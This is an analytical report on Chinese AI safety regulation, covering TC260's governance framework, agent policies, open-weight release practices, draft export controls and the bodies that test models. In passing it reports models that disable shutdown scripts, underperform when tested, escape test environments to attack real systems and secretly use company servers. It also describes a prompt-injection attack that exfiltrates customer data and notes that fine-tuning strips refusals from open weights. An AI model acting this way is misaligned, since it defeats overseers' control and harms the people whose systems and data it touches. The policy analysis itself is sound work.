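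The burden is probably heaviest for small companies. According to a Barron's article carried by Mint in August 2026, compliance costs can favour large companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. A start-up has to build the same question banks and pay for the same manual checks, and a delay of several months uses up a larger share of its money. Sheehan notes that Chinese developers still largely caught up with American companies while these rules were in force, though he credits talent and engineering resources rather than regulation.

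### Could officials use the procedure for frontier risks?

Kwan Yee Ng's suggestion that regulators could add biological weapons to the existing assessment is plausible because much of the administrative work is done. Officials already get access to a model before the public does, including a version without filters, and can withhold the filing number. Sheehan says regulators had only a crude understanding of algorithms when they began meeting companies in 2022, but years of designing tests and reviewing results have made them much more competent. Alibaba, DeepSeek, several universities and a police research institute helped draft the standard, so companies and state bodies have experience of agreeing on a test.

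But this experience is mostly in judging content. A tester can decide whether an answer about Chinese history is acceptable by reading it. To find out whether a model gives real help with a pathogen, the tester needs biologists, a comparison with what people can already find online, and secure handling of the results. Cyber tests require computer systems that the model can attack safely. The CAC may have access to such expertise through other state bodies, but the lawyers interviewed in 2024 all expected its inspections to focus on content.

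The pass marks would also have to change, because one complete and correct answer about a biological weapon could be enough to cause a disaster, whereas 15 unacceptable answers to 300 political questions would embarrass the regulator. Capacity is another problem. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and was considering a thorough review only for high-risk models. That would free staff for more demanding tests, provided the CAC defined "high-risk" by what a model can do as well as by how many people it might influence.

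Timing is the hardest problem to solve within the filing system. If a developer never offers a dangerous model to the mainland public, it never files the model, so better test questions would not help detect the danger.

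## Severe risks from advanced AI: frameworks, draft standards and the missing law

A developer that keeps a dangerous model in-house does not have to file anything with the CAC, and under the ethics measures its own committee usually decides whether the work may continue. Since 2024, Chinese officials and their advisers have described AI systems that seek power, resist shutdown, break out of test environments and improve themselves, but almost always in documents that carry no penalties.

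### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The broadest of these documents is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The standards committee released it in Chinese and English on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on the state news agency's website, the CAC guided the drafters, who included its own data and technology support centre.

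Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that the framework is not mandatory but serves as a benchmark, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). In the Chinese interview, which 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) reprints, he compares it to a ruler that regulators can hold up against a company. Officials cannot fine a company for ignoring the framework, but they may still use it to assess a company they are inspecting for another reason.

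TC260 sorts the risks into three classes:

- Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology, meaning the models, algorithms, data and computing systems. Examples are invented answers, poisoned training data and stolen model weights.
- Application risks arise when people misuse AI or when a system acts in the world. They include cyberattacks, robots that injure people and agents that exceed their permissions. An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out tasks of several steps, using tools such as a browser or an email account.
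- Derivative risks are the wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics. The possibility that AI escapes human control also belongs here.

In the English version's table of contents, the third class is "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another, though the Chinese word is the same in both.

The framework's list of risks covers both safety and security, as the word *anquan* does. TC260 counts other countries' export controls among the inherent risks of AI, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을...* (2026), a South Korean column, reports that the text also includes "cognitive warfare" and threats to state ideology, and that an appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty. A foreign delegation could agree with much of the framework's account of dangerous models, but endorsing the whole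 document would also mean endorsing a complaint about export controls.

### Loss of control and self-improvement

TC260 lists the risk that AI escapes human control altogether as a derivative risk. It also lists a more immediate form of loss of control among the inherent risks. To finish a task, a model may acquire permissions and outside resources without authorisation, bypass safeguards, deceive its evaluators, hide its abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

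A box in the text gives examples from industry reports. Some models told to shut down altered or disabled the shutdown script and kept working on their task. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Models also escaped a test environment by exploiting its flaws, then broke into real systems to raise their scores. TC260 does not name the models, but the last example resembles the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, attributes that intrusion to escaped OpenAI agents.

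Under application risks, TC260 warns that an agent with a legitimate task may decide by itself to attack a computer system, which in severe cases could cause large-scale cyber incidents without warning.

TC260 warns in the preface that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own progress, as models learn, optimise and improve themselves recursively, with each improvement helping to produce the next. It calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of this development will exceed what people can foresee and control. This is strong language for a standards committee, but TC260 does not propose slowing the process down in the preface.

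In its principles, TC260 calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority", but in the same paragraph it also calls for research into common rules on catastrophic risks. In a separate principle on preventing loss of control, it proposes a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI always under human control. The principle does not specify what should trigger an alarm or who would have to act on it.

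### What changed between versions

Version 1.0 already contained a loss-of-control scenario, and each later version made it more concrete.

| Version | Released | Loss of control | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power | General principles and countermeasures |
| 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | An unexpected "leap" in intelligence might come first; new principle on preventing loss of control | Grading of risks; more detailed advice for each stage of a system's life |
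| 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | Reported cases of models that resist shutdown, deceive evaluators and attack outside systems | Separate treatment of agents and robots; an agent risk framework |

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls version 1.0 of the framework a "declaration" and version 2.0 an "instruction manual". Version 2.0 contained more than 30 measures for the people who develop, deploy, run and use AI. For instance, it advised developers to make sure they could return to an earlier version of a model, and operators to keep logs. The technical measures also included kill switches.

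The Straits Times reports that an expert commentary on the CAC's website linked the new principle in version 2.0 to risks that threaten human survival, including a possible "AI breaking loose". In 2024 the drafters could write only that such a future was not impossible, but by 2026 they could describe incidents, such as a model disabling a shutdown script. Such a model is still far from one that competes with humanity for power.

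### How the grading works

SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports that TC260 introduced principles for grading risks in version 2.0. In version 3.0 they are in Appendix 1. The body of the framework names three dimensions for grading: the setting in which a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. The grade determines which safeguards are appropriate. According to OhmyNews, there are five grades, and each industry is to work out its own detailed rules.

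An agent that reads hospital patients' records and changes their medication orders works in a dangerous setting, because a mistake can kill. It is fairly intelligent, since it plans and acts without step-by-step instructions. Its scale may range from one ward to several hundred hospitals. An assessor would probably give the agent a high grade in a large hospital chain and perhaps a somewhat lower one in a small trial. If the same model only suggested recipes, it would be just as intelligent, but the grade should fall because the setting would be much safer.

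The grade therefore depends heavily on how people use a model. This makes sense for hospitals and recipe apps but suits frontier risks poorly. The Hangzhou company's unreleased model, for example, is very good at breaking into computer systems. If twenty engineers use it to write software, the setting looks ordinary and the scale is tiny, so only the model's intelligence points to a high grade. An assessor who weighted the three dimensions equally could give a modest grade to a model that would be very dangerous if someone stole it or it escaped.

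Whether this happens depends on the detailed rules. According to the OhmyNews column, the framework feeds into national standards, which feed into industry rules and then into each company's own grading. For frontier developers, the rules would need to give a model a high grade for a dangerous ability alone, however few people use it.

### The risk framework for agents

Appendix 2, on agents, takes up nine pages in Chinese, more than the other two appendices combined. Its measures, as OhmyNews describes them, resemble how an employer manages staff. Each agent has its own identity and only the permissions it needs. A person must approve high-risk operations. When the operator retires an agent, it cancels the agent's credentials and shuts down any processes still running. China has also issued a national standards document on agents' identities, GB/Z 185-2026.

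In Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）* (2026), lawyers describe an attack that these controls could prevent. An attacker hides an instruction in a web page, an email or a PDF. A company's internal agent reads it, mistakes the instruction for part of its task and sends customer data to an outside address. If the agent has no permission to open customer data, the attack fails. If it has permission but a person must approve every transfer to an outside address, that person has a chance to stop the transfer.

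Limited permissions also help when a model misbehaves without an attacker. But they work less well if the model obtains new permissions on its own, and human approval works less well if the model misreports what it is doing. TC260 lists both unauthorised access and deception among the inherent risks. The controls in Appendix 2 are therefore more useful against hackers and ordinary failures than against the models that most worry the drafters.

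### From OpenClaw warnings to the May policy

Agents became a political issue in China in early 2026 because of OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread quickly among Chinese users. AI Safety in China describes the official reaction. On 5 February the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database of "relatively high security risks" in some versions of OpenClaw. In mid-March CNCERT, the national emergency response team for cybersecurity, warned of malicious plugins, hidden instructions in web pages, and agents that misunderstand their users. A week later the Ministry of State Security warned in a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" that OpenClaw could help spread misinformation.

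TC260 then drafted a practice guide for installing, configuring, using and removing OpenClaw. An industry alliance ran security tests on cloud providers. Thirteen Chinese companies had already signed commitments on agent safety in early February. The warnings and the draft guide created no new legal duties, but they reached a large audience. The "lobster farming manual" drew more than a million views on one social network.

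HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路* (2026), a report on July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, mentions agents that changed system permissions at night, secretly used a company's servers for mining and emptied a safety manager's mailbox. Yang Xiaofang, an agent security expert at Alibaba, argued at the conference that companies now need to analyse how agents behave because an agent, unlike a fixed model, keeps changing.

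On 8 May the CAC, the planning commission and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents. They told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and they wanted users to keep the final decision over what an agent does on its own. They listed "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning and system vulnerabilities. In that context the phrase seems to mean an agent malfunctioning while in use, which is a narrower concern than humanity losing control of AI.

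English-language reports made the policy sound stricter than it is. The Straits Times writes that the guidelines "require" developers to act, and Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* calls them "rules". The Chinese title ends in *shishi yijian* (实施意见, "implementing opinions"), and the Mondaq lawyers describe the text as a policy document. It therefore belongs to the lowest level of the regulatory hierarchy, alongside the CAC's 2021 opinions on algorithms, and creates no penalties of its own.

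### A mandatory standard for agents

Outlook India reported in mid-September 2026 that China had begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, said it would be the first of its kind in the world. TC260 had made agent safety a priority in April, along with safety guardrails and the grading of AI applications, soon after it set up a working group on AI safety. By then Chinese drafters were also preparing a national standard on security frameworks for agents and an industry standard for the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to outside tools.

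Nobody may sell or provide a product that fails a mandatory standard, so this one could turn some of the advice in Appendix 2 into conditions for entering the market. Its effect on frontier risks will depend on which tests it requires. Requiring logs, limited permissions and a stop button would make everyday agents safer, but to address the incidents in TC260's box, the standard would also have to require testing whether the model behind the agent tries to disable the stop button or leave its test environment.

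Even a demanding standard might not apply to the Hangzhou company. If the standard covers only products and services that companies supply to others, it could exclude an agent that a developer builds for its own engineers, just as the filing system excludes unreleased models.

### Why there is still no AI law

China lacks such a law partly because the CAC can manage without one. Geopolitechs argues that the government became much more cautious about AI governance after its early enthusiasm. The CAC kept its influence through TC260 and the yearly updates of the framework instead of rushing out new binding rules. A technical document that a committee can revise every September is easier to correct than a law, which has to pass through the legislature.

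Officials present this flexibility as an advantage. In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster 央广网, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Research describes governance that runs alongside the technology and changes with it. He also mentions regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try new products under supervision and have room to make mistakes. The argument is reasonable for technical details such as test questions, but weaker for basic duties, because a law could require developers to test for severe risks and let TC260 choose the tests.

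Legal scholars have proposed duties of this kind. AI Safety in China describes new work by two groups that have each published a draft AI law. One group, scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, outlined ten changes for version 4.0 of their model law. One change addresses the "extreme safety risks" of foundation models, the large general models on which companies build other products. It would require developers to monitor and assess risks, and to take technical measures to prevent catastrophes caused by loss of control or by one failure setting off others. Another change would extend these duties to agents.

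The group at the China University of Political Science and Law, which published its draft in 2024, has now written a list of research topics. The group argues that risks, including misuse and loss of control, become "systemic and extreme" as AI grows more capable. It wants a legal framework with frontier safety standards, early warning, emergency procedures and accountability for extreme risks. The two groups increasingly share members as well as ideas, so an official draft is more likely to contain some of these proposals. But Geopolitechs is less hopeful than Sheehan and thinks that many academic debates have had little influence on policy.

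Official statements have become more definite since August 2026. Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that month that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation. On 15 September a ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, spoke of continued efforts to improve laws and regulations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). On 3 November the planning commission went further and promised faster work on a "basic, comprehensive" law. That phrase leaves open whether the law would contain duties on frontier risks or mainly promote the industry.

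### Do China's leaders take loss of control seriously?

The best evidence that they do is Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026. He said that AI should "always remain under human control" and that the authorities should pay close attention to its inherent and derivative risks. These are two of TC260's three classes of risk, so either the leadership adopted the committee's terms or the committee adopted the leadership's. The demand for human control is not new, but Xi also made a more specific call to keep refining measures against loss of control.

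On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass test environments, get around safety limits and attack real production systems. The CAC is the agency most likely to write a binding rule on the subject.

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, by contrast gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term. Its January 2026 safety report, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, opens with the state's campaign to spread AI through the whole economy and treats safety as a condition for that growth. A think tank's ranking does not bind the leadership, and the report came out half a year before the Hugging Face intrusion. In February, CAICT added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark, although the tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new list.

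Officials also worry about other countries' models. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote on 13 September that advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI could endanger China's critical infrastructure. State media were hostile when American AI executives called for slower development that month. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* quotes a China Daily editorial that called the proposals a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance. According to CNA, Chinese policymakers see AI as powerful but governable. That view is compatible with taking loss of control seriously, but it gives little reason to stop a domestic developer from training a stronger model.

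The lack of legal duties is the strongest evidence that China does not treat frontier risks as a high priority. It has issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, chatbots and AI companions, so its regulators can act quickly when they want to. Two years after version 1.0 of the framework, no comparable rule covered frontier risks. Part of the reason may be that regulators lack the technical means. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology support centre, told the state broadcaster that there was still an urgent need for regular professional testing of safety guardrails and for checks for poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components. A regulator that cannot yet test guardrails reliably would struggle to enforce a limit on dangerous abilities.

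The evidence suggests that the leadership sees loss of control as a real danger but not yet as a reason to restrict development. Officials have moved fastest on agents, where the failures are visible and remedies such as narrower permissions place little burden on the industry.

### What would turn guidance into obligation

The clearest sign of a shift to binding rules would be a numbered order from the CAC, or an article in a law, that requires developers to test their most capable models for specific dangers before using them, even internally. It would also have to specify what a developer must do when a model fails and the penalty for carrying on anyway. A longer framework or another speech would not have the same effect.

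The mandatory agent standard is likely to be an earlier but weaker sign. Once the draft is public, readers can check whether it covers internal use and includes tests for deception, escape and resistance to shutdown. The penalties also matter, because the Cybersecurity Law can oblige companies to meet a mandatory standard without providing a fine for every breach, as with the labelling standard.

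## How Chinese developers release open-weight models, and how the state may restrict them

Many of the safeguards in TC260's framework, such as kill switches and rollback to an earlier version, work only if somebody still controls the model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up that control, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Moonshot launched the model on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the full weights on 27 July, a day early.

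Chinese developers have largely decided for themselves when to publish weights. In October 2026, two ministries proposed export controls that would give the state a role in that decision.

### What a developer loses on release

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by staff at Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, bases its guidance on the fact that a company can release a closed model's weights later but can never withdraw them once released. After release, they explain, the developer cannot see who uses copies of the model or block someone who abuses one. If it finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but each downstream user decides whether to install it.

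The refusals that a developer trains into a model are still there when the weights are released, but they are easy to remove. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, can undo them with a small number of harmful examples. An attacker doesn't have to collect these examples, because the model itself will write them if prompted in the right way. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken the refusals by accident. Some developers try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated the best methods.

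Filters that screen questions and answers are weaker still, since whoever runs the model can leave them out. They can also leave out the labels that China has required on AI-generated content since 2025. For example, a person who runs an open video model at home can produce a fake news clip without a visible or hidden label.

The largest models need expensive hardware and skilled engineers, so for now the risk comes mainly from well-resourced groups. But one such group can remove a model's safeguards and publish the modified version for anyone to download.

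### The Chinese argument over openness

Supporters argue that open weights make AI safer. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims and study the model's internal workings, which an online service does not allow. A hospital or power company can search its own software for weaknesses without sending data to a supplier. Poorer countries get a strong model they could not have built.

Chinese writers also give strategic reasons for releasing weights. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of US computing power, as Cheung and Wang report. Publishing weights lets developers around the world improve Chinese models and lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to them. Gu Lingyun of Peking University calls open weights infrastructure with implications for sovereignty. A ministry or bank that has the weights can run a model offline on secret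 data, and no foreign company can cut it off. Li Zixuan, a manager at Zhipu, gave a commercial reason, saying that American customers would not accept a Chinese company's online service, so Zhipu had to be open to enter that market. ByteDance has nevertheless kept its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba sells Qwen 3 Max only as an online service.

Publishing weights has real safety benefits, but attackers receive the weights on the same day as defenders. Tse and colleagues accept that openness lowers the overall risk only if defenders adapt faster than attackers. The sovereignty argument shows that Chinese institutions need the weights of a Chinese model, but not that the developer must publish them, since it could supply them privately.

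A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing a model's weights changes little, because most people lack the computing power to threaten China's security with such a model, and the United States already has stronger ones. This is a good reply to fears of mass misuse, but it is less convincing about a criminal group that rents a cluster for a week to break into one company. Hardware will also get cheaper while copies of the model remain available.

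Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the Party is unlikely to shut down open releases over their possible use by dissidents, though foreign observers often expect it to. He reasons that anyone trying to reach many people in China has to use platforms with identity checks and surveillance. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more plausible trigger, and that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness and control. Xi encouraged open source in his July speech but also called for security and controllability.

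Chinese scholars have proposed several ways to draw the line:

- Chen Bing of Nankai University would let basic models through with a filing, subject frontier models to export controls and a security assessment, and generally keep technology vital to national security closed.
- Huang Li would ban the release of any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, or whose published parameters could help find weaknesses in computer systems.
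- Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University want a permanent centre to assess open-source models by capability and by how far they could spread. AI Safety in China reports that they see no urgent need for regulation yet, but think a jump in capabilities could quickly change that.

Huang's proposal responds most directly to frontier risks because it starts from what a model can do. The October draft is closer to Chen's but does not include the security assessment he proposed.

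### What developers promise and do

The AI Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body, organised the general safety commitments that 17 companies signed in December 2024 and the commitments on AI agents that 13 signed in February 2026. Neither set can bind third parties who download a signatory's model.

ByteDance appears to be investing more in safety. Alex Colville, the critic of the 2025 content standard, reported in the newsletter AI Under Heaven in October 2026 that the company was expanding its safety testing. Because ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, it can still act on problems that its testers find after launch.

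Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, citing the risk that people could use the model for harmful as well as good purposes. Selected security partners first tested it in controlled settings. The company then widened access and opened an online service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Such a delay gives defenders time to repair weaknesses that the model finds, and gives the company a last chance to withhold the weights. But this account comes from Z.AI's own statement of August 2026 and from guidance that its staff co-wrote. Tse and colleagues do not name the partners, give the test results or say what result would have kept the weights private.

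Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights only 11 days after launching the model. Like any host, the company can restrict cyberattack requests in its own Kimi service, but copies on other people's servers will still answer them.

### A framework for deciding what to release

Tse and colleagues wrote their framework as a companion to a more general one by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. Their framework applies only to open-weight models whose dangerous abilities approach or match those of frontier models, so it would not cover a small translation model.

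**Thresholds.** The framework adopts the red and yellow lines of the general framework. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards. The lines cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. An open-weight model should count as crossing a line at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer cannot add protection later. To decide how much lower, the developer considers four things:

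- the settings in which people may use the model;
- the people who might misuse it or cause an accident;
- the abilities that someone could draw out of it;
- society's capacity to withstand the harm.

The model crosses the threshold when the first three together outweigh the fourth. There is no formula or score, so two careful developers could disagree. Social resilience is also hard to apply to a worldwide release because it varies by country. If one country requires companies that make DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences and another does not, the same biology model might be acceptable in the first but not the second, yet publishing it makes it available in both.

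Before releasing a model, the developer should test the most dangerous version of it that an outsider could make. If the model refuses to write malicious software, testers fine-tune it to comply and then measure how good the software is. Auditors need full access to the weights for this, since ordinary questions show only part of what the model could do after tampering. Developers should repeat the relevant tests after any important change, such as giving the model new tools.

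Testers then compare the model with what people can already get elsewhere to find how much risk it adds. A model that exceeds the best closed models needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only simpler checks. The comparison can understate the risk, because an equally capable closed model may be available only through a service that blocks and reports attackers, and a published model would lack those safeguards. Many small increases in risk can also add up, so Tse and colleagues want developers to review the total periodically.

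A developer can release a green-zone model with open weights, provided that even a maliciously altered version would pose an acceptable risk. For a yellow-zone model, the developer can give access to approved researchers, offer an online service or release the model in stages. If a model crosses a red line, the developer suspends the release and evaluates the model again. Suspension does not help if the danger becomes apparent after the weights are published, when only hosting platforms and other outsiders can respond.

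Developers have to apply the most durable protection before training, by leaving dangerous material out of the data. A model trained without detailed instructions for a weapon is much harder to retrain to help build one than a model trained to refuse such requests. But a user can still give the model the missing documents, and researchers do not yet know exactly which training texts lead to which abilities.

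The developer decides whether to release a model's weights. Tse and colleagues mention proposals for internal open-source committees and emergency plans, and they want outside auditors for the most capable models, but nobody outside the company has a veto. They do not settle who is responsible when someone alters a published model and causes harm.

Their treatment of loss of control is the least convincing part. They adopt red lines for it but leave it off their list of risks that openness makes worse, because they see no substantial evidence that openness worsens it. Yet a company can switch off a model it hosts when the model begins to act outside its instructions, which it cannot do with downloaded copies.

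### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48. It contains a registration duty that took effect the same day and a draft list of technologies for future export controls. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, warns companies not to confuse the two.

The registration duty covers all 40 technologies on the draft list, 23 of which concern AI. A company must register before it sells one of them abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. The commerce ministry can require registration in other cases. Exports under way on 16 October must also be registered. The company reports the recipient, destination, technology, intended use and expected value, according to 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). It must decide for itself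 whether its technology is on the list.

The draft would add the technologies to China's catalogue of export bans and restrictions. That catalogue is based on the Foreign Trade Law, so the controls would be binding. The draft contains six bans and 17 restrictions for AI. A company could still export a restricted technology with a licence.

A large model's core technology falls under the restrictions if the model meets any one of three tests:

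- its training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten in public evaluations.

Core technology includes weights, source code, architecture designs and methods for faster training or use. ChinaTalk (2026) points out that the ranking test is very broad. A model could qualify through overall performance, a specialised skill, safety, training efficiency or the number of requests it receives. The draft does not specify who would rank the models.

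A separate restriction applies to models trained on "important data", which could harm national security or the economy if it leaked. The draft bans the export of models trained on the more sensitive "core data". A model can fall under either the data rule or the size test, though some news reports merge the two.

The proposed bans also cover AI with strong offensive cyber abilities. Colville lists systems with high success rates at generating and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping isolated test environments and replicating themselves. Tools that find weaknesses in software would need a licence, since defenders use them too. None of the banned AI categories in his summary covers biological or chemical weapons, although the draft separately bans some exports of pathogen technology.

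If the performance of the Hangzhou company's unreleased hacking model met the technical criteria, the ban would prevent the company from sending the weights to a customer in Singapore. The company could still use the model in its own offices, because the draft controls only exports.

### What counts as an export

The ministry answered press questions the same day. In its answers, which IT之家 reprinted, it distinguished between letting foreigners use a restricted model and giving them the technology.

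| How a restricted model reaches users abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Online service, app or API | No technology-export licence |
| Lightweight version on a user's device | No technology-export licence |
| Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| Installation on a foreign customer's servers | Export; licence needed |
| New open-source release | Automatic licence |
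| Technology already public | Outside the controls |

The division fits the safety problem fairly well, because a company that runs an online service can still watch for abuse and block it. But ChinaTalk notes that the exemption for public technology gives developers an incentive to publish large models before the catalogue takes effect.

### Applying the tests to Kimi K3

Kimi K3 almost certainly falls below the first threshold. ChinaTalk, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, puts the largest training runs of released Chinese models at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of that threshold. Kimi K3 easily meets the second, with more than two trillion parameters. It may also meet the third, because it ranked first for website coding in July, though officials might not accept that ranking. Meeting one test is enough, so the draft would restrict the model's core technology.

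A model can be huge without using much computing power if only part of it works on each token, which is a word or piece of a word. A common rule of thumb multiplies the active parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. Take an imaginary model with two trillion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time and trains on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (50 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 operations

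That is less than a tenth of the limit. If the model used all its parameters for every token, the figure would be 3.6 × 10^26, well above the limit. The parameter test therefore covers large Chinese models that the compute test does not, but a developer could avoid the parameter test by building a slightly smaller model.

The controls would cover K3's unpublished training code but not its weights, because Moonshot has already published them. To license that code to a company in India, Moonshot would have to register now and get a licence once the catalogue took effect. A successor with published weights would qualify for an automatic licence, unless its cyber abilities put it under a ban. It's unclear whether a general-purpose model could fall under that ban. Jincheng Tongda & Neal think the classification may depend partly on whether a system is designed mainly for sensitive uses.

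### How automatic is an automatic licence?

The ministry promises that companies can export almost as soon as they report. By contrast, Mondaq's *全球监管变局下中国科技企业出海合规* (2025) describes a two-step process for an ordinary technology licence. The company applies to the provincial commerce department for a review of the technology before signing a contract, then applies again after signing.

China has no established procedure for issuing automatic licences for technology exports. It does issue them for imported goods, and the usual wait is ten working days, according to Colville. A similar wait would barely delay a developer, and the ministry's answers do not include a safety test as a condition of the licence.

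Early experience suggests that registration places little burden on developers. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, software that helps models run faster. Colville thinks DeepInfer could count as restricted technology, because it speeds up the most used model on one popular platform. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Registration therefore took less than a week. However, the information comes from the social media account of a state broadcaster, which had reason to make the system look easy, and two well-known companies may have been processed faster than a start-up would be.

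The comment period ended on 15 November 2026. Until the ministries adopt a final catalogue, companies have to register but do not need the proposed new licences. For an earlier revision of the catalogue, the ministry asked for comments on 2 January 2025 and adopted the controls that July, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. At the same pace, the AI controls would take effect in spring 2027, but anyone planning a transfer would need to check the current catalogue first.

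### Safety rule, industrial policy or bargaining tool?

The ministry presents the measure as a safety rule. According to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a spokesperson warned that criminals or other non-state actors could use such technology against critical infrastructure, and said the measure would help keep AI under human control. The bans on malicious code and self-replication fit this explanation, but much of the rest does not. A model's popularity or training efficiency is a poor indicator of how dangerous it is, and the list also includes chip designs and translation systems for languages spoken in China. If safety were the main aim, a new open-source release would be the obvious point to require a test, but the ministry promises the least delay for these releases.

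Industrial policy explains more of the list. The size and ranking tests pick out commercially valuable models, and the rule on foreign control would make it harder for Chinese AI companies to move abroad. ChinaTalk connects that rule to Manus, a Chinese agent start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but Chinese authorities had the deal reversed. Global Times' *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management* criticises American funds for pressing Chinese companies to relocate, including an AI video company that moved its whole team to the United States. In July the commerce ministry had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Cheung and Wang report that officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence.

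Some Chinese-language commentators see the measure as a bargaining tool. World Journal's *反制美封鎖晶片 中收緊AI大模型出口* (2026) calls it a response to American chip controls, and a commentary in HK01 welcomes it as a source of leverage. The ministry denies targeting any country, though it promises easier exports to fellow members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. Colville points to the rare earth controls of 2025, when slow licensing disrupted supplies around the world. The same ministry could slow AI licences in a dispute with Washington. This would have little effect on models that are already public, but it could affect the next generation.

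The draft looks mainly like industrial policy, with a smaller set of real safety controls on cyber abilities. Its value in bargaining depends on how officials use it. Refusing a licence because a model failed a test for dangerous abilities would strengthen the case that the draft is meant for safety. If "automatic" licences start to take months after a new American chip restriction, that would suggest officials are using the draft to bargain.

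## The government and academic bodies that work on AI safety

China has no single institute for AI safety. A standards committee writes the requirements, a ministry think tank and several laboratories test models, and universities do much of the research. The commerce ministry would have to ask other bodies to design and run a safety test if it wanted to refuse an export licence because a model had failed one. A separate network represents China at international meetings on AI safety, so a foreign scientist who wants to compare tests of dangerous abilities needs a different contact from a diplomat who wants to discuss red lines.

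### TC260 and its AI safety working group

TC260, the committee behind the AI Safety Governance Framework, works under the Standardization Administration of China, the national standards authority. It cannot punish companies, but it has influence, mainly because the CAC uses its standards in the filing system.

Until 2026 a TC260 group for emerging technologies handled AI safety alongside subjects such as quantum computing. On 20 March TC260 announced a separate AI safety working group, WG9, as AI Safety in China reports. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs it. The four vice-chairs come from state bodies:

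- Zhang Zhen from CNCERT, the national emergency response team for cybersecurity;
- Wei Kai from CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank;
- Sheng Xiaobao from the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security;
- Hou Yuanwei from the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which foreign security researchers have linked to the Ministry of State Security.

If someone sends the group details of an unfixed weakness in a model, the police, and possibly the intelligence service, may well see them.

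At the first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou asked members to anticipate frontier risks. He also suggested exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's test results, so developers would not have to repeat the same test in each market. This is probably the most useful opportunity for foreign testing bodies, although an agreement would need government approval.

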